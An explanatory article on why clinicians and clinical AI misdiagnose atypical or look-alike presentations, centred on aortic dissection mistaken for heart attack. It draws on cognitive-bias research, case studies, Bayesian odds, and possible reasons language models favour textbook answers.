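# Recognizing atypical presentations that look like textbook cases in clinical AI

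## How clinicians recognize disease and why first impressions stick

Diagnosis is inferring which disease a patient has from their symptoms, examination and test results. Most people with a common disease roughly match the textbook description, but some have an atypical presentation, in which the symptoms, signs, test results or course of the illness differ from the usual picture of their disease. A look-alike case resembles a textbook case but differs from it in a way that changes the diagnosis or the right care. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied the thinking behind errors such as mistaking one for the other, and computer programs that give medical advice can make errors with the same patients.

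A clinician who meets a new patient forms a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings. In *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, Corrao and Argano (2022) write that a disease gets onto the list because it is likely or because it is dangerous enough that somebody has to rule it out. The clinician then narrows the list with discriminating findings, which favor one candidate over another.

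How a clinician produces the list from memory is unclear, as Corrao and Argano admit, but script theory offers an explanation. In *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015) write that physicians hold medical knowledge in bundles called illness scripts and fit new information about a patient into them. A script has three parts, which *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training* lists as the enabling conditions (who gets the disease, and in what circumstances), the fault (what goes wrong in the body) and the consequences (the symptoms and signs). A script for a heart attack might include older age, smoking and high blood pressure as the enabling conditions, a blocked artery in the heart as the fault, and heavy chest pain, sweating and a changed heart tracing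 as the consequences.

Teachers, examiners and AI researchers mostly work with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This allows it to answer questions about a vignette in ordinary prose. A decision-support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific diagnoses, warnings or recommendations. It may contain a language model or something as simple as a points score.

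### Why the fast answer is usually right

Experienced doctors often recognize a disease before they have consciously reasoned about it. Psychologists commonly describe two modes of thought, a fast one that matches patterns and a slow one that works through hypotheses. Corrao and Argano observe that experts use the fast mode more than novices do, and with much better results, because they have many scripts to compare the patient with. A novice has few scripts, considers a wider range of possibilities and takes longer to tell them apart.

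A first guess is also usually right when it names the more common disease. *A Novel Tool for Distinguishing Type A Acute Aortic Syndrome* reports about 200 heart attacks per 100,000 people a year, against 3 to 16 cases of acute aortic syndrome, a group of emergencies in the wall of the body's main artery. A doctor who had to choose between just these two, and who answered "heart attack" every time without examining anybody, would be right in roughly 93% to 99% of cases. (The true odds among patients with chest pain are somewhat different, since not everyone with either condition has chest pain.) A habit that is right this often is hard to unlearn, and a doctor may go a long time without seeing it fail.

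### A torn aorta that looks like a heart attack

Aortic dissection is the most common acute aortic syndrome. The aorta carries blood out of the heart. In a dissection, the inner layer of its three-layered wall tears, blood enters the wall, and the layers split apart. Surgeons call it type A if it involves the ascending aorta, the part nearest the heart, and type B otherwise. Type A dissection kills very quickly without surgery. *Delayed Diagnosis of Aortic Dissection* cites a 2022 registry update that put mortality at 0.5% per hour for these untreated patients. The traditional estimate, that 1% to 2% of patients die per hour in the first day or two, is higher but rests on data from the 1950s.

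The textbook symptom of aortic dissection is "tearing" or "ripping" pain. The *2022 ACC/AHA Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Aortic Disease* (Beckman, 2022) notes that patients more commonly report sharp or stabbing pain in the chest or back that starts abruptly and is worst at the start. A doctor who waits for the word "tearing" will therefore miss many typical dissections as well as atypical ones.

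An aortic dissection can cause chest pain like a heart attack's, and it can also produce the same test results. The coronary arteries, which feed the heart muscle, branch off the aorta close to the heart. If the dissection reaches their openings, the muscle loses its blood supply. The ST segment of the electrocardiogram (the heart tracing, or ECG) then shifts, and troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, rises. These results correctly show that heart muscle is dying, but the cause is the dissection, which the usual heart attack treatment does not target.

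Several findings help to distinguish the two. Beckman lists a blood pressure difference of more than 20 mm Hg between limbs, a missing pulse, a new murmur from a leaking aortic valve, and signs of a stroke, all of which occur when the dissection affects the valve or the branches of the aorta. A known aneurysm (a bulge in the aorta), a connective tissue disease such as Marfan syndrome, or a family history of aortic disease should also raise suspicion. A chest X-ray may show a widened shadow around the aorta, but it is too unreliable to confirm or rule out dissection. A low D-dimer, a blood test for the breakdown products of clots, makes dissection unlikely in a patient already at low risk. Clinicians usually confirm the diagnosis with CT.

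Mistaking an aortic dissection for a heart attack is dangerous because treatment for a heart attack can make a dissection worse. Doctors treat a heart attack by reopening the blocked artery with a clot-dissolving drug or a stent, and they give other drugs to keep new clots from forming. Tsigkas, Kasimis and colleagues (2011) warn in *A successfully thrombolysed acute inferior myocardial infarction* that clot-dissolving treatment in a dissection can extend the tear, rupture the aorta and cause uncontrollable bleeding. Their patient had the ECG of a heart attack and received the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase. The symptoms and ECG then improved as if the artery had reopened, which must have seemed at first to confirm the diagnosis, but the patient had a dissection and died of it.

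Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Diagnostic dilemmas in acute type A aortic dissection with acute myocardial infarction*, describe a 52-year-old man whose doctors placed a stent and gave him two antiplatelet drugs and heparin. An ultrasound two days later showed an aortic dissection. Surgeons repaired it, but he bled massively afterwards and died about three weeks after the pain began. Zhou and Chen concede that the stenting procedure may have caused the tear, which weakens the case as evidence of a missed diagnosis.

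Some evidence suggests that the milder drugs may not increase deaths. Hori, Morikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Use of Anti-Thrombotic Drugs and In-Hospital Mortality in Acute Aortic Dissection Patients*, reviewed 685 patients and found that those already taking clot-preventing drugs when the dissection began did not die significantly more often. Among type A patients, 14.3% of those on the drugs died in hospital, compared with 16.4% of the rest. But these patients had survived long enough to reach a specialist hospital, and taking a daily tablet differs from receiving a clot-dissolver or a full loading dose before a stent. Regardless of the drugs' effects, treating a dissection as a heart attack delays the right care. A type A dissection needs rapid control of heart rate and blood pressure and an emergency operation. In the registry data that Beckman cites, 18% of patients treated surgically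 died, compared with 57% of those who received drugs alone.

In *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) reviewed 630,275 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments in 2017 and 2018 and found 98 new cases of acute aortic syndrome, about one in 6,400 visits. Emergency doctors missed 16 of them, and in 7 of those 16 the working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome, the category that includes heart attacks. ST changes appeared in 7 of the 13 missed patients with a usable ECG, compared with 11 of 81 promptly diagnosed patients. The percentages in the paper's abstract, 43% and 15%, do not quite match these counts but show a difference in the same direction. The median time to diagnosis was 19 hours for the missed patients and 2 hours for the others. By 90 days, 38% of the missed patients had died, compared with 18% of the others, though the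 group is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Schönbeck and colleagues also tested a simple decision-support rule on the old records. It gives one point each for a high-risk condition, high-risk pain and a high-risk examination finding, and calls for a CT scan if the patient scores two or more or the D-dimer is positive. The rule would have called for a scan in 55 of the 59 patients whose records held enough information to apply it. Those 59 included only 5 of the 16 missed patients. The rule would have caught all five, but the other eleven charts lacked a needed item, so its usefulness depends on clinicians collecting that information.

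### Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure

Medical writers have named many ways a first impression can go wrong. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, counted 28 named biases in 16 articles. Three of them matter most here, and they overlap.

Anchoring is holding to a first impression despite later evidence against it. Awanzo and Thompson give the example of a clinician who mistakes a dissection for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting data to change course. Confirmation bias is looking for, or giving more weight to, evidence that supports the favored diagnosis. A clinician who orders a second troponin but never measures the blood pressure in the other arm may be showing this bias. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis or plan before the available information justifies it, for example by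 calling the stenting team before anyone has felt the pulses.

These descriptions of the error don't explain why a competent person would fail to use contrary evidence in front of them. The best-known experimental answer comes from outside medicine.

### Water jars and chess

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out quantities of water using imaginary jugs. In one problem, described in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), they had to obtain 100 units using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that could be solved the same way, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3, which many people never saw. He then set a problem that only the short method could solve.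 Many volunteers declared it impossible, while people who hadn't done the earlier problems solved it quickly.

When a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Practice seems to make it worse. Crooks and McNeil varied the number of warm-up problems from none to 40 and found that flexibility afterwards fell steadily with more problems.

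Experts can also show the effect seen with the water jars. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest win. Half of the International Masters found the three-move mate, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the next rank down. When the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar mate no longer worked, all of these players found the three-move mate.

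To measure the size of the effect, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players. International Masters distracted by the familiar mate did about as well as undistracted players rated three standard deviations below them (50% against 63%), and so did Masters (18% against 13%). Candidate Masters and their comparison group both scored zero, so that match is weak evidence. Still, a player rated three standard deviations below an opponent would almost never win a game against them.

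The eye movements are most relevant to diagnosis. Players who had found the familiar mate said they were looking for something shorter, and evidently believed it, but their eyes stayed on the squares that belonged to the familiar solution. Bilalić and colleagues argue that the first idea steers attention toward information that fits it, so the person finds mostly fitting information and the idea looks better and better. When Bilalić and McLeod told players that the quick mate had been on the earlier board too, one insisted, "It is a different problem; it must be."

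Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to this. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 club-level novices. In a position where the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and there no expert chose it, nor did most of the novices. Experts, then, do notice when the familiar answer fails outright. They are vulnerable when it is good enough to pass. (Only one position tested the "good enough" condition, so the equal split between experts and novices may not be general.)

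A dissection with ST changes seems uncomfortably close to the "good enough" position. "Heart attack" explains the pain, the tracing and the troponin, but not a weak pulse in one arm, which the doctor may not have checked for. The diagnosis is a serious mistake, but the findings the doctor is focused on don't reveal it. This is an argument by analogy. Bilalić and colleagues only propose that the same mechanism underlies bias in medicine and elsewhere, and doctors, unlike chess players, may have other patients waiting.

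### Distracting findings in medical vignettes

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 vignettes based on real patients. The study examined salient distracting findings, which are details that catch the eye and suggest a disease the patient does not have. One vignette described a heavy drinker with spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest and an enlarged, irregular liver, which point to cirrhosis. The distracting detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error caused by it.

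Each vignette had three versions: one without the distracting finding, one with it at the beginning, and one with it at the end. Every student saw 12 different cases, four in each version. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens so the researchers could time how long students spent reading each.

The experiment timed students' reading mainly to distinguish between two explanations of the error. If a distracting finding causes premature closure, the student settles on a diagnosis early and hurries through the rest, so reading time should fall. If it creates a conflict between rival diagnoses, the student has more to weigh and reading time should rise.

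| Condition | Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting finding | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Finding at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Finding at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

An early distraction cut accuracy by 59% and a late one by 38%, calculated from these means before rounding (the paper's text has 61% and 36%). Errors that matched the distraction more than doubled in both conditions, so general confusion doesn't fully explain the students' mistakes. Students read about 11% faster with the distraction at the beginning than without it, which fits premature closure and counts against the conflict explanation.

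The late condition is harder to interpret. Students made nearly as many distraction errors there, yet their reading time did not differ reliably from the undistracted condition. They had read almost everything before they met the misleading detail, so their errors can't have come mainly from a failure to read on. Al Essa and colleagues also accept that students may have read faster after an early distraction because of confirmation bias, skimming for support for the idea they already had.

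Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. The instructions told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct", which encourages premature closure. The students also did badly without any distraction, scoring 0.27 out of 1. Al Essa and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with residents, who are qualified doctors in training, showed a similar pattern of errors.

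### Junior doctors in a simulated emergency

Doctors at the bedside have to gather the findings that a written vignette would give them. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, reviewed 70 simulation sessions in which 25 Australian interns, doctors in their first year after graduation, treated a computerized mannequin while actors played the nurse and other staff. The four scenarios were fluid in the lung after knee surgery, internal bleeding, an opioid overdose from a prescribing error, and low blood sugar in a fasting diabetic patient. The "patient" and the nurse asked questions such as "what are you thinking?" to draw out the intern's reasoning, and two specialists scored the recordings for signs of bias.

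Interns showed anchoring in 76% of sessions and premature closure in 79%. The most common error, at 90%, was search satisfying, which means they found one diagnosis and stopped looking for further causes or complications. None of these rates changed over the intern year, although teamwork and leadership improved.

The interns still reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, more than 80% of the total, typically in about four minutes. Either anchoring is often harmless, as one would expect if first impressions are usually right, or the assessors were applying the label to ordinary quick thinking. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it is a small pilot with repeated sessions from the same few people, and only one of the two assessors was unaware of the research questions. Prakash and colleagues report that anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis, but the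 coefficient they give lies outside its confidence interval, so the size of the delay is unknown. They also link anchoring to premature closure, but this link is partly a product of the questionnaire, since one of its two items for premature closure asks whether the intern tended "to anchor".

### Is it bias or missing knowledge?

Some researchers think bias is largely the wrong explanation for these errors. They argue that a doctor who mistakes a dissection for a heart attack often does not know well enough what distinguishes the two. Al Essa and colleagues interpret their own results this way, citing earlier experiments by members of their group in which distracting information did no harm to physicians who knew the diseases well, particularly the findings that discriminate between look-alikes. Prakash and colleagues raise a related concern about their own study. Their interns all knew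 how the simulated conditions present but often had gaps in their knowledge of how to manage them, so some of what the assessors scored as bias may have been ignorance.

The usual reply is that doctors often miss diagnoses they know well. Bilalić and McLeod quote the physician Jerome Groopman, who concluded from a review of medical errors that most misdiagnoses came from "cognitive traps" and not from ignorance of clinical facts. Groopman was judging these errors in hindsight, when the right answer seems obvious. The chess result is stronger evidence. Every player who missed the short mate found it once the familiar one was gone, so the familiar idea must have been what stopped them. The student experiment also supports this reply, though more weakly. Accuracy fell on the same cases when the only change was a misleading detail.

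But the chess result also supports the view that these errors come from gaps in knowledge. Half of the International Masters saw past the familiar mate and no Candidate Master did, so more knowledge does protect against them. The two views are probably closer than their advocates make them sound. A first impression blocks a better answer most easily when the better answer is only weakly known, and knowing which findings separate this disease from the one it resembles seems to help. The views differ mainly on remedies. Those who blame bias favor checklists and deliberate reflection, while those who blame gaps in knowledge favor teaching about look-alike diseases.

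It is often impossible to tell why a doctor missed a particular patient's diagnosis. One patient in the Swedish records was over 70, had a history of aortic aneurysm, and came in with sudden chest pain that spread to the back. The troponin was raised and the ECG showed nonspecific changes. The working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome, and doctors took 19 hours to find the torn or bleeding aorta. An emergency doctor would very likely have recognized the aneurysm and the sudden pain spreading to the back as warning signs in an exam question. The chart does not record whether this doctor overlooked them or considered them but gave more weight to the troponin.

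## What makes a presentation atypical, and when it resembles another disease

Being atypical and resembling another disease are different problems, although they often occur together. The Swedish aneurysm patient's presentation was close to the textbook description of an aortic emergency but also resembled a heart attack. Other patients have symptoms so unusual that they don't resemble any particular disease. Research on diagnostic error has mostly studied atypical presentations in general, and researchers don't agree on what counts as one.

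Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers that examined atypical presentations and diagnostic errors together. All but one reported a link, though in 14 the link was only that someone had named the atypical presentation as a contributing cause. Twenty-two papers did not define "atypical", and the others used different criteria even for the same disease. Several heart attack studies counted every patient without chest pain as atypical, while Fang and colleagues (2022) counted only patients whose main complaint was throat discomfort.

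In their abstract, Harada and colleagues count 30 papers with a definition, but in their results they count 34. The correct number is 34, because they list 29 papers sorted into patterns and 5 in which physicians or reviewers judged how typical each patient was. Four of the 34 came out after the first literature search in February 2024, so the abstract probably gives the count from before the search was updated.

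The most widely used definition comes from a 2008 review by Kostopoulou and colleagues. It calls a presentation atypical if it has few "prototypical" features, which may be the most frequent ones, those of advanced disease, or those that textbooks commonly list. These can differ widely, as they do in ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube, and can cause fatal bleeding. Birch, Torres Molina and Oliver (2022), in *Not Like the Textbook*, write that the classic trio of a missed period, vaginal bleeding and abdominal pain occurs in only a third of cases, so most patients are atypical if "typical" means having all three.

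### Four kinds of feature

Harada and colleagues propose sorting a patient's features into four kinds, according to how they relate to the disease the patient actually has.

- Primary features are the classic ones that textbooks always list, such as chest pain in a heart attack.
- Suggestive features are not classic but would still make a doctor think of the disease. Shock and sudden fluid in the lungs suggest a heart attack.
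- Uncommon features are known to occur in the disease, but in few patients. The paper's example is fatigue, dizziness or poor balance in multiple sclerosis.
- Chameleon features are unusual for the patient's disease and classic for a different one, such as a sudden change in mental state caused by a stroke.

The same finding can be a different kind of feature in different diseases. For example, ST changes on an ECG are a primary feature of a heart attack but a chameleon feature of a dissection.

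Each kind can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. Harada and colleagues identified four of these in the literature as having a high risk of diagnostic error.

| Features present | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive only | Acute coronary syndrome with fluid in the lungs as its only sign | 5 |
| Suggestive and uncommon | Lung cancer causing new neurological symptoms in a patient already known to have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 15 |
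| Uncommon only | Acute coronary syndrome with throat discomfort as its only symptom | 8 |
| Uncommon and chameleon | Stroke with psychiatric symptoms only | 1 |

All four patterns lack primary features, but they mislead in different ways. Fluid in the lungs still points toward the heart, but a doctor who sees throat discomfort may not think of the heart at all. A stroke patient with only psychiatric symptoms is worse off, because the symptoms point to the wrong specialist.

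The pattern with chameleon features is the closest to a look-alike case, but only one paper supports it, a Russian review of strokes that resemble other conditions (Demin and colleagues, 2019), which has no patient data of its own. This doesn't mean such patients are rare, because Harada and colleagues were sorting definitions, and a broad definition can cover many kinds of patient. For example, they put several studies of heart attacks without chest pain under "suggestive and uncommon", but some of those patients may well have had stomach pain and vomiting that looked like a digestive illness.

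Primary plus chameleon is also one of the 12 combinations that Harada and colleagues do not single out, yet it describes many of the patients whose dissection looks like a heart attack. Such a patient may have abrupt, severe chest pain, which is a primary feature, and ST changes, which are a chameleon feature.

The patient in Birch and colleagues' report had much the same combination. She was 25, had lower abdominal pain, and told emergency doctors that she had miscarried two weeks earlier at another hospital. Abdominal pain is a main symptom of ectopic pregnancy, but she had no vaginal bleeding. Her cervix hurt when the doctors moved it, and she was tender under her right ribs. They took these as signs of pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the womb and tubes that can spread to the area around the liver. They attributed her raised pregnancy hormone level to the miscarriage. An ultrasound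 showed a mass on the right and free fluid in the pelvis, and the radiology resident raised the possibility of ectopic pregnancy, but the doctors sent her home with antibiotics. The next morning a senior radiologist recognized the mass as an ectopic pregnancy, and surgeons found blood in her abdomen and a tube that had apparently ruptured.

Her abdominal pain was equally typical of ectopic pregnancy and pelvic inflammatory disease, so it did not help distinguish them. The main weakness of the four-feature scheme for look-alike cases is that it sorts findings by how well they match one disease, not by how well they distinguish between two. Harada and colleagues intend the scheme for teaching, research and case review. They advise against using it to score patients or make decisions on its own, and they note that nobody has tested it on patient data.

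### Chameleons and mimics

Stroke specialists call a whole case a "chameleon" when it is a stroke that looks like some other condition, so doctors tend to miss it. A stroke mimic is another condition, such as a migraine or a seizure, that looks like a stroke, so doctors tend to misdiagnose it as one.

*Diagnostic Accuracy in Teleneurological Stroke Consultations* reports both false positives and missed cases among patients whom neurologists assessed remotely. The neurologists diagnosed a stroke or a related disorder of the brain's blood supply in 654 patients, but 120 of these (18.3%) had something else, most often an infection or a seizure. They made the opposite error much less often, missing 27 (4.8%) of the 561 patients who did have such a disorder.

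Erring in this direction is sensible if false alarms do little harm, which is mostly true for stroke. *Exposing blind spots* (2025) notes that missing a stroke raises the risk of illness and death, while giving clot-dissolving treatment to a patient with a mimic carries a low risk of bleeding in the brain. Only one of the 120 patients with mimics in the remote consultations received that treatment. The same reasoning would be dangerous for heart attacks, because one of their mimics is aortic dissection.

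*Diagnostic challenges of focal neurological deficits during an acute take* reports that between 2% and 26% of strokes in emergency departments are chameleons. It explains that the true rate is hard to know because studies can count only the strokes that are eventually diagnosed.

Rincón Cuenca, Herrera Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of chameleons in patients with ischemic stroke*, found 78 chameleons among 635 patients at a hospital in Bogotá, or about 12%. They counted a patient as a chameleon if a standard screening test for a drooping face, a weak arm and abnormal speech was negative and nobody raised a stroke alert. Altered mental status was more common in chameleons than in the other stroke patients (38% against 24%), as was dizziness (30% against 16%).

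Nearly a quarter of the other patients, then, also had altered mental status, which Harada and colleagues class as a chameleon feature. Presumably most of them also had a drooping face or a weak arm, which are distinctive enough to make a doctor think of stroke despite the confusion. Chest pain isn't distinctive enough to point to a dissection in the same way, because a heart attack also causes it.

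Doctors can also confuse two diseases when neither presents atypically. *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls* (Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues, 2022) sorts 836 cases of diagnostic error into 21 recurring pitfalls, and lists confusing one disease with another separately from being misled by an atypical presentation. Its examples of confusion include mistaking a dissection for a heart attack and mistaking stasis dermatitis, a skin inflammation caused by poor circulation in the legs, for cellulitis, a bacterial infection. Ordinary cases of stasis dermatitis and cellulitis can look very similar.

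Both pitfalls were among the five leading types, but the study can't show how common either is in practice. Most of its cases came from malpractice claims or from specialists whom the researchers asked for examples. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* also treats overlapping symptoms as a major cause of error. Breathlessness and wheezing, for instance, suggest COPD but also occur in heart failure, asthma, pneumonia and lung cancer.

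### How often atypical patients get the wrong diagnosis

*Diagnostic errors in patients admitted directly from new outpatient visits* (Watanabe, Miyagami and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of 321 patients whom a Tokyo university hospital admitted straight from their first outpatient visit, and found diagnostic errors in 39 (12.1%). Harada and colleagues report from this study that 64.1% of the patients with an error had an atypical presentation, compared with 29.4% of the others. These percentages correspond to errors in 25 of the 108 patients with atypical presentations (23.1%) and 14 of the 213 other patients (6.6%). These error rates are more useful to a doctor who has the patient in front of them.

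| Presentation | Error | No error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 25 | 83 | 23% |
| Typical | 14 | 199 | 7% |

The odds of an error were about 4.3 times as high for atypical patients (25 to 83) as for typical ones (14 to 199). After adjusting for other factors, Watanabe and colleagues put the ratio at 4.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.81 to 9.40. The interval is wide because there were only 39 errors. The adjustment is also partly questionable because it included length of stay and death in hospital, which an error could affect, but the crude and adjusted ratios are close.

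The team used two checklists to classify what had gone wrong in the 39 cases. The most common failure was giving too much weight to a competing or coexisting diagnosis on one checklist, and atypical presentation on the other. Many of these patients may therefore have had presentations that resembled another disease, though the team didn't count them separately.

An experiment can control the presentation directly. Liberman, Apley and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Acute Stroke Diagnosis Using Simulation Scenarios*, had 27 neurologists and emergency doctors assess simulated patients in a total of 100 runs. The researchers built the runs from four basic cases: a typical stroke caused by a blocked artery, an atypical one, a brain hemorrhage, and a complex migraine that imitated a stroke. The doctors recognized the typical stroke every time. According to Harada and colleagues' table, 35% of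 the physicians misdiagnosed the atypical stroke, whose symptoms were mild. (Liberman and colleagues' abstract counts runs instead of physicians, so the 35% may really be a share of runs.)

The same doctors missed the hemorrhage in 36% of runs and called the migraine a stroke in 83%. They weren't reluctant to diagnose a stroke, although they may have been expecting one because the study was about stroke diagnosis. Interruptions also affected the doctors' confidence in their diagnosis, especially when no witness was present to describe what had happened.

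Because the researchers wrote the cases, they knew which ones were strokes. But they used one basic case to represent all typical strokes and another to represent all atypical ones, so the gap between 0% and 35% could partly reflect the details of those two cases.

By far the largest study, *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000), used a registry of 434,877 confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 American hospitals between 1994 and 1998. A third of the patients had no chest pain when they reached the hospital. Those without chest pain were on average seven years older than the rest, and were more likely to be women or to have diabetes.

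| | No chest pain | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay before reaching hospital | 7.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Heart attack confirmed at admission | 22.2% | 50.3% |
| Treatment to reopen the artery | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| Died in hospital | 23.3% | 9.3% |

Doctors had confirmed the heart attack at admission in only half of the patients with chest pain, and many of the others were probably waiting for test results, so the admission figures are not error rates. The comparison between the groups is more informative. Doctors recognized heart attacks much less often at admission in patients without chest pain. These patients were also older and sicker, and they had waited longer before coming in. After adjustment for such differences, their odds of dying were still 2.21 times those of patients with chest pain, but a registry can't show how much of that increase came from late diagnosis. The registry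 also leaves out patients whose heart attacks were never diagnosed, so it probably understates the problem.

### Rating a case after the diagnosis is known

These three studies used different methods to determine what was atypical. Canto and colleagues applied a simple rule about chest pain, and Liberman and colleagues designed the presentations themselves. In the Tokyo study, physicians read each record and judged whether the presentation was atypical. Harada and colleagues describe atypicality as the gap between a physician's image of the typical disease and the patient's actual presentation. By this description, two physicians with different images of the disease could rate the same patient differently and both be right.

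The Revised Safer Dx Instrument, a checklist for finding diagnostic errors in medical records, is meant to make such ratings more consistent. For one of its items, reviewers rate how typical the presentation was on a graded scale. A graded rating gives more information than a yes or no, and Harada and colleagues cite earlier work in which error rates differed between slightly and very atypical patients. *Recommendations for using the Revised Safer Dx Instrument* (2019) explains that reviewers needed a structured tool because record reviews had often relied on subjective judgments and reviewers frequently disagreed about whether an error had occurred.

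The checklist can't remove the effect of hindsight. A reviewer has to know the final diagnosis to judge whether the presentation was typical of it, and that knowledge can distort the rating in either direction. When the reviewer knows that a patient had a dissection, the pain spreading to the back stands out, and the case can look more typical than it did at the time. But a reviewer who knows that a colleague missed the diagnosis may look for an excuse and decide that the case was atypical, which would exaggerate the link between atypical presentations and errors. In the Tokyo study, the same two physicians judged both whether the presentation was atypical and whether there had been an error, and they belonged to the department whose patients they were reviewing.

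The record may also be biased. If doctors who suspect a heart attack never compare the blood pressure in the two arms, a typical sign of aortic dissection may be missing from the chart, and the case looks atypical because of the error. Hiding the first doctor's decision from the reviewers who rate the presentation would help, but it wouldn't recover findings that nobody recorded.

Some measures of how typical a presentation is don't depend on the final diagnosis. Liang and colleagues (2009), whose Chinese study Harada and colleagues include, graded patients with a blood clot in the lungs by their scores on two standard checklists that doctors use to estimate the chance of a clot before any scan, and counted low scores as atypical. Hautz and colleagues (2019) asked doctors in Switzerland to rate how typical each of 755 patients was of the diagnosis they had just assigned. The diagnosis was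 more likely to change later when the doctors had rated the patient as atypical.

The Swiss result is encouraging for anyone designing a warning system, because doctors can give that rating while there is still time to act on it. However, the rating measures how well the findings fit the working diagnosis, which may be wrong. A dissection that closely resembles a heart attack would be rated as typical and would not trigger a warning. To catch it, someone has to compare how well the findings fit each disease.

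### How one finding changes the odds

Odds are a convenient way to make that comparison. Suppose that among patients with a certain kind of chest pain there is 1 dissection for every 200 heart attacks, and ignore all other causes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The doctor then finds a weak pulse in one arm, which occurs in 40% of dissections and 2% of heart attacks. The finding is 20 times likelier in a dissection, a figure that statisticians call its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

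new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/200 × 20 = 1/10

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 20,100 patients, 100 have a dissection and 20,000 have a heart attack. The weak pulse occurs in 40 of those with a dissection and 400 of those with a heart attack. Finding it therefore raises the chance of a dissection from about 0.5% to about 9% (40 of 440).

A heart attack is still ten times as likely as a dissection. A doctor or computer program that had to name only the most likely diagnosis would choose heart attack both before and after feeling the pulse, and would usually be right. But a 9% chance of a dissection is far too high to ignore when the treatment for a heart attack could kill the patient. Suppose that missing a dissection is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary CT scan, and that the scan is always right. Scanning is then worthwhile whenever the odds of a dissection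 are better than 1 to 50. The weak pulse raises the odds from well below that threshold to well above it, even though heart attack remains the most likely diagnosis.

Chameleon features lower the odds of the correct diagnosis. If ST changes are ten times as common in heart attacks as in dissections, finding them would take the odds of dissection from 1 to 10 back down to 1 to 100, and a doctor who followed the rule strictly would not scan. So a doctor can reason perfectly from the findings they have and still miss a look-alike case, which means a missed diagnosis isn't always a sign of bias.

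This multiplication assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease, but often they aren't. A weak pulse and low blood pressure in the same arm usually have one cause, so multiplying by both counts much of the same evidence twice.

A normal pulse is only weak evidence against a dissection. It occurs in 60% of dissections and 98% of heart attacks, so it lowers the odds of dissection from 1:200 to about 1:327. If the doctor never checks the pulse, the odds stay at 1:200, and the doctor can't distinguish the 40 dissection patients with a weak pulse from everyone else.

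## Why a language model may give the textbook answer

A language model reading a complete vignette has the decisive finding in its input, unlike a doctor who never checks the pulse, but it may still name the disease that the case resembles. This mistake looks like the Einstellung effect in chess players, but it may have a different cause. There are at least six possible causes, and several could contribute to the same wrong answer.

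| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The training text contains mostly classic cases | More errors on presentations that are rarer in the text, even in new vignettes | Inferred from poor results on rare diseases |
| The model has memorized the test question | Errors on altered versions of published questions, but not on new ones | Direct evidence of memorization in some smaller models, but not that it causes this error |
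| The decisive finding has no effect on the answer | Deleting the finding changes nothing | Inferred from behavior |
| The finding has an effect, but too small a one | Deleting the finding makes the wrong answer even more likely | Direct, but from triage and X-rays, not look-alike cases |
| The model lacks the medical knowledge | It also fails a direct question about the relevant fact | Tested directly, and mostly counts against this explanation |
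| The common disease really is more likely | The answer changes once the finding is strong enough | An argument from probability |

"Direct" means that researchers measured the supposed cause itself, in the training data, in the model's internal numbers, or by asking for the missing fact. Otherwise, they inferred the cause from wrong answers, which usually fit several explanations.

### Classic cases in the training text

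During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. If "crushing chest pain" and "sweating" usually lead to "heart attack" in the training text, the model learns to give that continuation a higher probability. Rare combinations of findings provide fewer examples to learn from. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of knowledge that seldom appears in training text, reports good performance on common conditions and severe deficits on rare diseases.

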